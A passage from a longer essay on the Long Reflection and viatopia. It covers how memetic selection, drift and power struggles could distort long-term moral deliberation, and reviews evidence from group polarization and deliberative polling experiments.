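Under decoupling, people think while their AI systems compete. The Long Reflection applies Christiano's other option, pausing, to all of humanity. People would first make the world safe, then put off their largest and least reversible projects until they had worked out what was worth doing. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020) and *What We Owe the Future* (2022), respectively.

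### Safety first, then thought

In Ord's plan, which *What is existential security* quotes from his book, humanity first reaches existential security, then holds the Long Reflection, and then sets about achieving its potential. Existential security means that the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is low and stays low. A small yearly risk can still be too high, because it accumulates over time. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a 10,000-year reflection. For a 99% chance, the yearly risk would have to be about one in a million.

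During the reflection, people would avoid bold and possibly irreversible steps until they were confident about their broad aims. Ord's examples of such steps include genetically improving human biology, and MacAskill's main one is settling other star systems. A research agenda quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) suggests a reflection of "perhaps tens of thousands of years", and MacAskill has mentioned both 10,000 years and a million in interviews. He considers 10,000 years a trivial delay for a species that might last for billions of years.

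MacAskill wants people not only to debate but also to try different ways of living in different societies, with fairly free migration between them, according to passages from his book quoted in the essay *The long reflection as the great stagnation*. He counts migration from one society to another as some evidence that the second is better for those who move, but he does not think faster economic growth or higher fertility shows that a society is morally superior. He would also stop any culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, possibly by limiting each country's population, and would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power.

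MacAskill therefore wants selection among cultures to continue, but through argument and migration instead of war and birth rates. He hopes that cultural evolution will then guide the world towards better views. This will work only if argument and migration favour merit.

### From the Long Reflection to viatopia

MacAskill has since made the Long Reflection one option among several. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) introduces viatopia, a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares aiming for it to lost travellers heading for high ground before they know their destination. The footnoted version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best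 feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of all the ways the future could go, ranked from worst to best.

In the footnotes, MacAskill also says he no longer wants to assume that reflection would take a long time, because superintelligent AI could do so much thinking that the process might be short in calendar time. A shorter pause would be easier to defend against outside rivals, but it would not help against selection inside the discussion. A small advantage compounds with each round of argument, and AI systems that did 10,000 years' worth of debate in a month would go through just as many rounds.

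Another footnote mentions arrangements in which communities pursue different ideals and members can leave, such as the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia". In MacAskill's version, people's free choices would lead the best societies to win out over time. This relies on selection to find good values, which works only if people choose well.

MacAskill also doubts that reflection would make people's moral views converge. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse describe moral reflection as at least partly a random walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. In a simple random walk, the typical gap between two walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 100 times as much reflection would typically put them ten times as far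 apart.

Some of today's agreement may come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If a reflection removed such pressure, people might disagree more than they do now.

Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore place more hope in trade than in agreement. Suppose most people want a future that looks good by common sense, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Partly because of such possibilities, MacAskill now thinks that a future in which humanity survives has an expected value of 5–10% of what it could be, whereas in 2022 he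 thought it was below 1%.

Trade lets groups keep their differences, but it makes the balance of power more important, since a group with nothing to offer gets little. Trade also requires people to know what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that some ideas might work like Anna's traps, so that most people who consider them come to accept them, and that these ideas could also prevent any further change of mind.

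MacAskill's list of conditions for viatopia includes organizing collective deliberation so that better arguments win. Dai objected in the comments that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most people lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. Another commenter, David Mathers, asked why anyone should be better at describing a good intermediate state than a good final one.

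### Why a pause needs a single authority

A country that paused alone would lose ground to countries that did not. Bostrom (2004) gives the general argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*, which begins with two ways evolution could go wrong while producing ever more complex and intelligent beings.

In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, people upload their minds to computers and replace their own abilities with rented modules, first for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for making decisions. Those who prefer to think for themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The result might be a highly advanced economy with nobody conscious in it. In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious, but evolution favors a life of endless, repetitive work. Bostrom argues only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will avoid these outcomes, not that either will happen.

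A government could protect play, friendship and philosophy within its borders by taxing ways of life that crowd them out. But if this made its economy less productive, selection would act on governments instead. Suppose two countries start with equally large economies, which grow by 3% and 2% a year because the second country gives up some growth so that its people can reflect. After about 236 years, the first economy is ten times as large as the second. The second country's leaders might foresee this and abandon the policy early.

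Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, so no outside competitor can punish it for being less productive than it could be. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced. It could leave most of life alone and permit experiments, since it could still step in if an experiment threatened its constitution.

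Ord hopes for something weaker. He suspects that the best route to existential security is the minimum set of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He worries that a world with a single point of control could become totalitarian or make bad values permanent. But Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a minimal set of rules if no country can break them. If the rules have to hold for 10,000 years, even Ord's version probably needs a singleton of some kind.

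### Selection for the people in charge

Ending competition between countries does not end competition for control of the singleton, which begins with the singleton's founding. Bostrom describes a war between shifting coalitions as one route to a singleton. If advanced minds could permanently and verifiably commit themselves to an alliance, the winning coalition would never break up and would in effect be a singleton. Bostrom would rather create one directly, without a war. But even a peaceful founding would give most influence to those whose consent the others needed, and they would mostly be the winners of earlier contests.

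Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) also argues that most of MacAskill's own examples of long-lasting values became dominant through conquest, and that nobody has authorized longtermists, the people who want to shape the far future, to legislate for humanity. A founding vote by the whole world would answer the complaint about consent, but views that had already spread by force would keep their advantage.

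If terms last ten years, the highest office changes hands a thousand times in the 10,000 years after the founding, each time going to somebody who wanted it and knew how to get it. Suppose one citizen in ten cares more about power than about the reflection, and such people are three times as likely as others to reach office. They then hold a quarter of the posts and can use them to change how the next officials are chosen, which may raise their share further.

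AI could end this turnover. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years or more. Such an institution would have no elections for ambitious people to win, but any mistake its founders made would last as long as the institution did.

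The need for stability can also bias the discussion. Bostrom requires a singleton to prevent challenges to its constitution from arising internally. If participants in the reflection began to favour the view that the constitution was unjust, the authority would have to suppress that view or risk its own survival. This would make that conclusion much harder to reach than others, whatever its merit.

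Someone must also decide when the reflection ends. *Why viatopia is important* describes MacAskill's proposal for a global constitutional convention whose members repeatedly extend it as they discover more questions that need thought. This avoids the bias of a fixed closing date, but the delegates would be voting on whether to keep their own jobs, and there will always be another question to justify an extension.

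### How a small faction can take over

Suppose that humanity solves all these problems. The authority is honest, nobody is poor, and billions of people take part in the discussion. One faction has 1% of the members, so the odds that a randomly chosen member belongs to it are 1 to 99. These odds grow by 5% in each round of discussion, perhaps because the faction holds enjoyable meetings or because its members have more children. After n rounds the odds are

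(1/99) × 1.05ⁿ

The faction has about 10% of members after 50 rounds, half after about 94, and 99.4% after 200, without winning any argument on merit. Those 200 rounds take up 2% of a 10,000-year reflection if each lasts a year, and still only half if each lasts a 25-year generation.

The calculation assumes that the advantage never shrinks. In practice, rival factions might start holding enjoyable meetings too. That would slow the takeover, but every faction would then spend its effort on meetings, and views that are hard to make enjoyable would still be at a disadvantage.

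*The long reflection as the great stagnation* lists several ways an idea can gain such an advantage. It may be fun to believe, make the believer look good, help a group coordinate its demands for resources, or brand people who reject it as wicked. Outside a Long Reflection, ideas also spread if they help their holders survive and have children. The essay argues that peace, population caps and a ban on settling space would weaken this practical influence but not the others. People would still adopt some ideas for good reasons, but the fear is that they would more often adopt them for bad ones.

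### Limits on copying, fixed votes and random panels

The best defence depends on how the faction grows. Limits on reproduction will stop a faction that grows by having more children than others. Such limits would be essential in a population of uploads, because an upload can copy itself at once and the copy needs no childhood. Bostrom mentions doubling times of days or less. If one upload in a population of a million began copying itself, the number of its copies doubled every week, and no other uploads copied themselves, its copies would be about half the population after 20 weeks.

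A limit on copying doesn't stop the faction from winning converts. Suppose half of its 5% advantage came from births and half from conversions. If the limit removed the advantage from births, the faction's odds would still grow by about 2.5% per round, and it would reach half of the population after about 186 rounds instead of 94.

Population limits can also interfere with the evidence that MacAskill wants from migration. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* points out that a country at its limit would have to turn people away. If the United States and its allies already counted as too powerful, they might have to stop immigration at once, and the number of arrivals would no longer show how many people wanted to live there. If births pushed a country over its limit, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce the limit humanely.

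A constitution could fix the number of votes without restricting reproduction. Each founding member would have one vote, which all their descendants or copies would share. A faction would then not gain votes by reproducing, but it would still gain one whenever it converted someone who holds one.

The constitution could also remove the reward for conversion by giving votes to traditions instead of people. If Buddhism started with 7% of the votes, it would keep them whether it gained or lost followers. But a good argument would then have no more effect on the outcome than a catchy slogan, even if it changed a billion minds. The rule would also encourage factions to take over existing traditions, since a few determined members could change how Buddhism's 7% was used while keeping the tradition's name.

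Random selection deals with a different advantage, a faction's greater willingness to take part. If members of the 1% faction are five times as likely as others to volunteer for an assembly, they will make up 4.8% of the volunteers. An assembly chosen by lot, with compulsory attendance, would on average contain 1%. Campaigners would not know whom to lobby until the names were public, but they could start then.

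A randomly chosen assembly reflects what the population believes at the time, so once half of humanity has joined the faction, about half of the assembly will belong to it too. A small assembly can also miss rare views by chance. If it has 100 members, there is a 37% chance that none of them holds a view shared by 1% of the population. If each assembly decides what schools will teach before the next one meets, a view that goes unrepresented several times in a row may disappear. Experiments with small deliberating groups suggest that discussion may also shift the members' views.

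None of these measures would help against people who had made themselves impossible to persuade. A summary of MacAskill's later work, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, raises the possibility that people will be able to choose their exact beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot might choose unshakeable certainty. Suppose a faction with 1% of the population converts one outsider in 200 each round and gives each convert this certainty. Because nobody leaves, the faction would make up half the population after about 136 rounds. The authority could ban such changes, but it would then have to decide which kinds of conviction were too strong.

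### Hanson's objections to stopping

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the whole plan is a mistake. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, on his blog Overcoming Bias (2021), he argues that irreversible change is normal. Many small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. For example, nobody decided at a single moment that most people would live in cities. To prevent all such changes for centuries, a government would have to control far more of life than it would to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic.

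Hanson quotes another critic, Felix Stocker, who doubts that humanity could get rid of existential risk without first making momentous and irreversible decisions. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* explains that making the world safe would probably require large choices about global governance, space and cognitive enhancement, which are among the choices people were supposed to put off until they had finished reflecting.

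Stopping change would also affect the values of the people reflecting. Hanson expects them to get used to a static world of discussion, and many of them to come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prevent it from ending, and it might last forever. Stocker asks why people who could spend 10,000 years on philosophy together would ever want to stop.

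A commenter on *The long reflection as the great stagnation* notes that strong commitments to helping others often come from distress at the state of the world. People who grow up when every urgent problem is solved or on hold may never form such commitments. They would then judge what matters without a motive that shaped many earlier moral reformers. The commenter claims only that this would make their judgement different, not that it would make it worse. The insulation itself would cause this change, even with no rival or persuader involved.

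In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects to MacAskill's wish for a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Hanson explains why he values this competition in his later writing on cultural drift. He argues that humans owe their success to culture, which improved because groups with harmful practices died out or copied groups that did better. This worked as long as there were many separate cultures that faced real danger and changed slowly enough for the results to show.

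Hanson believes all three conditions have weakened. Most of the world's cultures have merged into a few very large ones, wealth and peace allow harmful norms to persist, and norms change faster than before. Without selection to correct them, norms drift towards dysfunction, because most random changes to something that works make it worse. His main example is falling fertility, which could shrink the populations that hold the norms that cause it. By this reasoning, a Long Reflection would be close to the worst possible arrangement, because it would deliberately create a safe world with hardly any competition and then leave its culture to change for thousands of years.

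The Price equation from the opening section separates the two parts of this argument. Let Z be how well a culture helps its members survive and multiply. Safety pushes the covariance between Z and success towards zero, because badly run cultures no longer shrink. This leaves the average change in Z as each generation passes on its culture. Hanson's prediction follows if this change is usually negative, but people could make it positive by noticing and repairing their mistakes.

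*The long reflection as the great stagnation* gives reasons to doubt that they would. Practical work teaches people to follow chains of logic and accept unwelcome results, and philosophers benefit from living in a society that respects these habits. Without economic growth, one person can get richer only if another gets poorer, so people would put their effort into politics and write moral arguments that they deserved more. The essay also observes that Japan closed itself off for centuries without any great intellectual advance that its author knows of, and claims that ideologies indifferent to truth have become more entrenched in universities than in businesses, which lose money when they are wrong. Dai's suspicion that good standards of reasoning spread largely by conquest adds to the doubt.

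These examples are weak evidence. Japan's rulers closed the country to keep control of it, not to find out what was valuable, and a civilization organized around inquiry might do better. Universities may also differ from businesses in whom they attract. Financial losses and collapsing bridges lead people to correct practical mistakes rather than mistaken values.

### Drift among equals

Agreement can emerge even if no tradition has any advantage. Suppose 100 communities each have their own moral tradition, and all the traditions are equally convincing and equally good for their members. In each generation, every community picks a community at random, possibly itself, and adopts the tradition that community held in the previous generation. By chance, some traditions are not copied by anyone and are lost for good, so the number of traditions can only fall, and eventually one is left.

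Each tradition has a 1% chance of being the survivor. The survivor takes about 200 generations on average to replace the others, twice the number of communities. At 25 years per generation, this is 5,000 years, well within the time MacAskill and Ord have in mind. With only ten communities, it would take fewer than 20 generations, or less than 500 years, so Hanson's concern about a world with only a few large cultures applies to this kind of drift too. People at the end would see that humanity had started with 100 views and agreed on one, and they might easily conclude that humanity had discovered the truth.

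Drift can also defeat a tradition that deserves to win. Suppose one of the 100 is better than the rest, and that communities are 1% more likely to copy it as a result. A standard approximation from population genetics gives its chance of taking over as

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where s is the advantage and N the number of communities. With s = 0.01 and N = 100, the chance is 2.3%. With an advantage of 10% it is 18%. Almost all of the remaining probability belongs to traditions that are no better than average, because a new or rare view can easily disappear by bad luck before its advantage has had time to matter.

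This model supports only part of Hanson's argument. Neutral drift has no direction, so it is as likely to preserve a good tradition as a bad one of equal appeal. Getting a decline requires also assuming that new variants are usually worse than what they replace and that people fail to notice. The model also omits any attempt to prevent the loss.

### Correcting errors on purpose

Perfect copying would stop some kinds of drift. Bostrom expects that advanced beings could use error-correcting codes to make copying mistakes negligible, and could check that each upload's copy was identical to the original before running it. But values can also change because people grow up, learn things, gain new abilities or meet new ideas. To prevent all of these changes, a society would have to ban all experiment and improvement, which would leave it no use for a Long Reflection and which Bostrom considers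 undesirable in itself.

He suggests "safety pacts" as a more flexible safeguard. Before changing yourself, you give people you trust the power to reverse the change if they believe your earlier self would not have approved of it. An upload could appoint a copy of its earlier self. A civilization might ask some of its members to keep the original standards and review how the others change.

Such reviewers would catch a gradual decline that nobody living through it had noticed, but they might also reverse real progress. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Given the power to undo the moral change since then, the priest would probably use it. Giving the reviewers time to learn the arguments makes them better judges, but it also exposes them to whatever changed everyone else's minds.

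An archive is less intrusive. Suppose that in each generation, each of the 100 communities has a 1% chance of reviving a random tradition from a complete record instead of copying a living one. Drift then never ends in permanent agreement. In the long run, two communities picked at random share a tradition about a third of the time, or about 5% of the time if the chance of revival is 10%. The archive keeps bad traditions available along with good ones, so people would still need to judge between them.

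### Keeping diversity

Separation preserves variety too. If the 100 communities formed ten groups of ten that never copied from outside, each group would settle on a single tradition within about 20 generations, but ten traditions would survive as long as the separation lasted. Mistakes could not spread between groups, but neither could discoveries. At the end, the groups would have to choose between the ten views or make the kind of trade that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe.

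A commenter on MacAskill's essay proposed going further, with many types of civilization, ways for new types to arise, and selection designed to favor the types with the highest welfare. Bostrom similarly suggests that, since laws and customs partly determine which ways of life succeed, a singleton could change the conditions so that worthwhile ones do. This would answer Hanson by restoring selection instead of removing it, and the selection could reward something better than conquest.

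The designers would need a measure of welfare, though, and strong selection tends to exploit the faults in a measure, as it did in Anna's search for arguments. Migration is a natural candidate, but it can mislead. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* describes a country whose people have few children and are slightly happier, and which maintains its population by attracting young people from a country with large families. The first country would rank higher on migration even though it could not exist without the second. A society that was good at begging or extorting resources from its neighbours would look attractive for a similar reason.

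### Survival and being right

Hanson calls a culture dysfunctional if it is bad at surviving and growing, which is a different failing from being wrong about what matters. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but that wouldn't make the outcome good. MacAskill relies on the same distinction when he refuses to treat fertility or growth as signs of moral superiority. A society might understand the good life unusually well and still have too few children to replace itself.

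Such a society must still survive to keep reflecting. It therefore has a strong reason to watch for norms that threaten its population, but a much weaker reason to let competition choose among the other norms. An authority could maintain a minimum population, for instance by supporting parents whenever numbers fell too low, and leave everything else to discussion.

How one judges the exchange also depends on what one wants from the future. *Robin Hanson on the long reflection*, a reply to Hanson, suggests he might agree that a Long Reflection would make the future better by present values, but still reject it because he doesn't want to steer the future towards those values. His book *The Age of Em* describes a fast-growing economy of emulated workers that contains little of what people value today, and according to the reply, he doesn't consider this a bad outcome.

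Refusing to pause would not leave people free to choose their future either. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi discusses futures that competition produces without anyone choosing them, and asks whether the agricultural revolution was one. If farming spread because farmers could feed more people and so outnumber their neighbours, it would have spread whether or not it made anyone's life better. Hanson's kind of selection would have favoured farming, though the people who had to live with the results might not have approved.

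## Human groups that deliberate apart from the public

No civilization has held a Long Reflection, but researchers have often brought small groups together to discuss political questions for a few hours or days. Participants hear little from campaigners and advertisers during these discussions, so most of what changes their minds comes from one another or from the organizers. If ideas still gain support for reasons unrelated to merit, then shutting out campaigners and advertisers is not enough to insulate reflection from memetic selection.

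The comparison cannot show what idealized minds would do, because these participants have ordinary brains and little time, and they bring opinions from outside. A weekend is also too short to show whether small distortions would fade or compound over a thousand years. The experiments record how opinions changed, but only rarely whether they improved.

### Like-minded groups in Colorado

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, report an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and people from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups. Each group discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

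Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. Opinions within the groups had also become more alike, even when people gave them anonymously. Like-minded people tend to hold a more extreme version of their initial view after talking among themselves, a tendency the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the law of group polarization.

The two cities moved in opposite directions on the same questions, so by any single standard of merit, at least one must have moved away from the better answer. Someone who thinks each person's values have their own correct development could reply that people in both cities were finding out what they really cared about. That is easier to believe about civil unions than about global warming, where much of the dispute is about facts that are the same in both places.

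### How the pool of arguments tilts

One of the two causes Sunstein gives is an imbalance in the arguments a group hears. A group that leans one way will think of more arguments for that side, so the imbalance exists before anyone judges whether the arguments are good.

Suppose there are ten equally good arguments on each side of a question. Each person can think of three for the side they favor and one for the other, chosen at random. In a group of six who all favor the same side, the chance that nobody mentions a given supporting argument is 0.7⁶, or 12%. For an opposing argument, it is 0.9⁶, or 53%. On average, the group hears 8.8 arguments for its side and 4.7 against, so each member's surplus of supporting arguments grows from two to about four. If confidence depends on this surplus, everyone becomes more extreme, even though they were all honest and considered every argument they heard.

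With three people on each side, the group hears 7.5 arguments for each side, so everyone's surplus falls to zero. Evenly mixed groups therefore become more moderate through the same mechanism that makes like-minded groups more extreme.

More time would help the like-minded group if its members kept thinking of new arguments at random. After five rounds they would have heard all ten supporting arguments and, on average, 9.6 of the opposing ones. But if they thought only of arguments for their own side, they would never hear an opposing one, however long they talked. Whether a long reflection among like-minded people corrects itself depends on whether they keep raising objections to their own beliefs.

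Sunstein's other cause makes that less likely. People compare their views with those of the people around them and adjust to fit in, while people with doubts keep quiet. In Colorado, participants' anonymous answers also shifted, so they were not merely hiding their disagreement. But wanting to belong can change what people sincerely think, so the anonymous answers do not rule it out as a cause.

Some arguments can also be more persuasive than others, whatever the group's initial leaning. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 jury-eligible citizens. The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the amount their median member had favored before discussion. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for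 a lower one. When jurors instead rated the severity of punishment on a scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. The direction of the shift therefore depended partly on whether jurors answered in dollars or on a scale, which has nothing to do with what a defendant deserves.

Discussion also made the mock juries' dollar awards more erratic, so the size of an award depended even more on which jury heard the case. No one was campaigning outside these juries. The upward bias and the added variation came from selection among arguments inside the room.

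### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, has organized discussions that usually turn out differently. According to Colorado Politics (2026), he began developing the method, called deliberative polling, in the late 1980s and ran the first such poll in Britain in 1994. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, invite them to discuss the issues in small groups with a moderator, and survey them again at the end. Participants also question experts who disagree with one another.

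*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example, "America in One Room". In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas in groups of about 13, discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions without taking part. Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided at the start on 26 of the 47 proposals on the agenda.

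The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The movement was statistically significant on 20 when compared with the control group, which hardly changed. The table shows average support for some of the proposals before and after the weekend, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come back legally | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
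| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

In all these cases the two parties moved in the same direction. The gap between them narrowed mainly because one side moved further than the other, except on the Green New Deal, where the changes were too small to be statistically significant. On aid to Central America the parties moved towards each other, but that was less typical. When both sides move the same way, they may be responding to better arguments or to an asymmetry like the one in the mock juries. The figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

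The people with the most extreme views moved as well. Someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down, so some of this would have happened anyway, but the movement was significantly larger than in the control group on all 26 proposals. The parties also came to dislike each other less. Democrats' average warmth rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

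Most of the changes in policy views faded after participants returned to ordinary politics. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants again ten months later, during a bitter presidential campaign. Their views had moved most of the way back, and there appeared to be no lasting effect compared with the control group. Yet a year after the weekend, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, while the control group favored him by 4. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to greater political engagement.

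Fishkin and colleagues do not think the reversion undermines the poll as a way of consulting the public, because the organizers want to know what people think when the arguments are fresh. An AI that took its goals from a reflection could also record the conclusions on the last day and ignore later changes. But the same people would have given it different instructions in September and the following July, and someone would need a reason to prefer the September instructions other than that the organizers had arranged the deliberation that produced them.

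### Polls with an AI moderator

Human moderators are expensive, so Fishkin's team has tried to replace them with software. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* (2025) describes a poll on climate and energy held online in 2021, with 962 participants in 104 groups and a control group of 661. The software gave each speaker 45 seconds at a time, prompted people who had said little, and intervened when someone was uncivil. It let each group decide when it had finished with a topic, by prompting members to say whether they had covered the arguments on both sides. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as earlier participants had rated human moderators.

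Opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many proposals, Republican support rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants, and most Republicans remained wary of a fixed date for giving up oil and gas.

Some of this was learning, since agreement with factual statements about climate change, which scientists can check, rose most among the people who had started out most opposed to climate policy. Participants also became more worried, and greater worry was associated with greater support for action, but there is no comparable way to check how worried a person ought to be.

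The method is still in use. *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that a statewide poll reduced polarization on subjects from immigration to health care. In October 2025, for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab gathered 202 people from across the country and another 52 from Colorado to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers.

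### Why the results differ

The Colorado groups became more extreme and the deliberative polls brought opponents together, but the two designs differ in several ways at once. The polls mixed people with different views, briefed them on arguments from both sides, and used moderators who tried to get every argument discussed. They also didn't ask for a group decision or even a show of hands. Participants gave their final answers in confidential questionnaires, which reduces the pressure to conform.

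The briefings alone were probably not enough. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls that tested the parts of the method separately, in which people who only received information changed their views little or not at all. It is still unclear how much of the effect came from the mixed groups and how much from moderators and secret answers. In Colorado, participants' anonymous answers still became more extreme, so secrecy alone does not seem to prevent polarization.

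According to one psychological theory, group deliberation works mainly because members hold different views. In *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, Mercier and Landemore (2012) defend the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people evolved the ability to reason in order to convince others and to evaluate others' arguments. This would explain why people are so prone to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for reasons to believe what they already believe, since the habit is useful for winning arguments. The bias is puzzling on the more traditional view that reasoning exists to help individuals correct their own beliefs.

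The bias does little damage if someone on the other side is looking just as hard for opposing reasons. It does more damage when a person reasons alone or with people who agree, because nobody supplies those reasons. Mercier and Landemore do not count this second case as deliberation, which they say requires people to examine and answer one another's arguments from at least two opposed points of view. By this definition, the groups in Colorado deliberated very little, even though they reasoned a good deal.

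### What this implies for sealing people off

The theory gives some reason to expect convincing arguments to be good ones. People who argue mostly want support for their own side, but listeners want to avoid being misled. In *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, Landemore and Mercier (2012) argue that discussion must on balance improve people's beliefs, since otherwise nobody would gain by listening, and so nobody would gain by arguing. They grant that rhetoric sometimes fools people, but think true claims are easier to defend under calm examination.

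This argument is weaker for values, because a mistake about what makes a life worthwhile may not have harmed an ancestor and may not harm Bob's community either. Mercier and Landemore believe the theory extends to moral and political questions if some answers are better than others, but the clearest tests come from problems with known solutions, such as logic puzzles.

If the theory is right, an arrangement that removes competitors should keep opponents. The lone thinker in Christiano's simulation would be reasoning under the conditions in which people reason worst, and copies of her would form a like-minded group. Landemore and Mercier allow that a disciplined person can argue the other side in her head, or that a group can appoint a devil's advocate, but they think both are less reliable than a real opponent.

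The political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer have argued that when people deliberate, most of the change in their views comes from private thought. Their evidence is an Australian citizens' jury that met in 2000 to discuss a controversial road through a rainforest. Most of the changes in the jurors' attitudes came while they were visiting the site and hearing witnesses, before they formally deliberated. Landemore and Mercier reply that the jurors had been talking the whole time, over lunch and while deciding what to ask the witnesses. Nobody recorded those conversations, so we can't tell from this case whether the jurors persuaded themselves or one another. It is also only one jury, and its result fits poorly with the polls in which information alone changed little.

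As the members of a long reflection come to agree, they lose the opponents who checked their reasoning, a problem that a weekend of deliberation does not face. The last defenders of a minority view may be tired or few, and once they are gone the group is like-minded, as the groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs were. Keeping some people committed to unpopular views would help, but they would have to resist persuasion for reasons other than the quality of the arguments, which would be a fault in any other member.

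### Who writes the briefing

In a deliberative poll, the briefing largely replaces participants' memories as the source of arguments. This corrects the tilt towards the majority's existing views, but gives the briefing's writers great influence over what everyone hears. In "America in One Room", organizers took most of the five topics from a survey of what voters wanted candidates to discuss, and drew the proposals from candidates and other policymakers. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked the briefings for balance. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

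These precautions work better against a slant that favors one party, because the other party's experts will notice it, than against assumptions that both parties share. The standard of balance can also favor some kinds of argument over others. The briefings set out the strongest evidence-based case for and against each proposal, which suits claims about how wages affect employment better than claims about loyalty or sacred duty.

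The choice of participants matters in a similar way. Only registered voters attended, so no undocumented immigrants were in the room when participants discussed whether to make them leave the country. Many participants spoke about undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and opinion moved strongly in the immigrants' favor. Nobody knows whether hearing from the immigrants themselves would have moved it further, or whether hearing from workers who competed with them would have moved it back.

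Funders may also influence a deliberation, since they usually have some say in its topic. *Results of America in One Room*, a Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab page on a later poll about democratic reform, lists an organization called Helena as both a co-organizer and a funder, though this is not evidence of bias.

With 104 groups, organizers could measure their own influence by having several teams write briefings independently, assigning the briefings to groups at random, and seeing how far the groups' conclusions differed. An AI could similarly test an extrapolation by repeating it with different influences.

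### Shapiro's objection

The political scientist Ian Shapiro argues in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* (2017) that making deliberation part of politics is a mistake, because people with intense preferences and ample resources will take over the institutions meant for it. Deliberation needs good faith, which no rule can create, and rules that push people to agree give power to whoever can hold out longest. A jury that must be unanimous may examine the evidence thoroughly, or it may give in to a crank who is willing to stay longer than everyone else, in which case the verdict looks like a consensus but is the result of bargaining.

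Pressure from outside can have the same effect. In 2009 several centrist Republican senators showed interest in working with the White House to limit emissions, but they abandoned the idea when the Tea Party movement threatened to run primary challengers against them. Shapiro prefers two strong parties that argue in public and answer to voters for what they do in government.

Deliberative polls avoid much of this. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* shares Shapiro's complaint that self-selected participants are often intensely motivated and unrepresentative, and offers random sampling as the remedy. Because participants answer in private and don't need to agree, a crank cannot hold out for concessions. Shapiro's alternative relies on elections, in which voters can punish a government whose policies fail, but no later election would reveal that a reflection on ultimate values had gone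 wrong.

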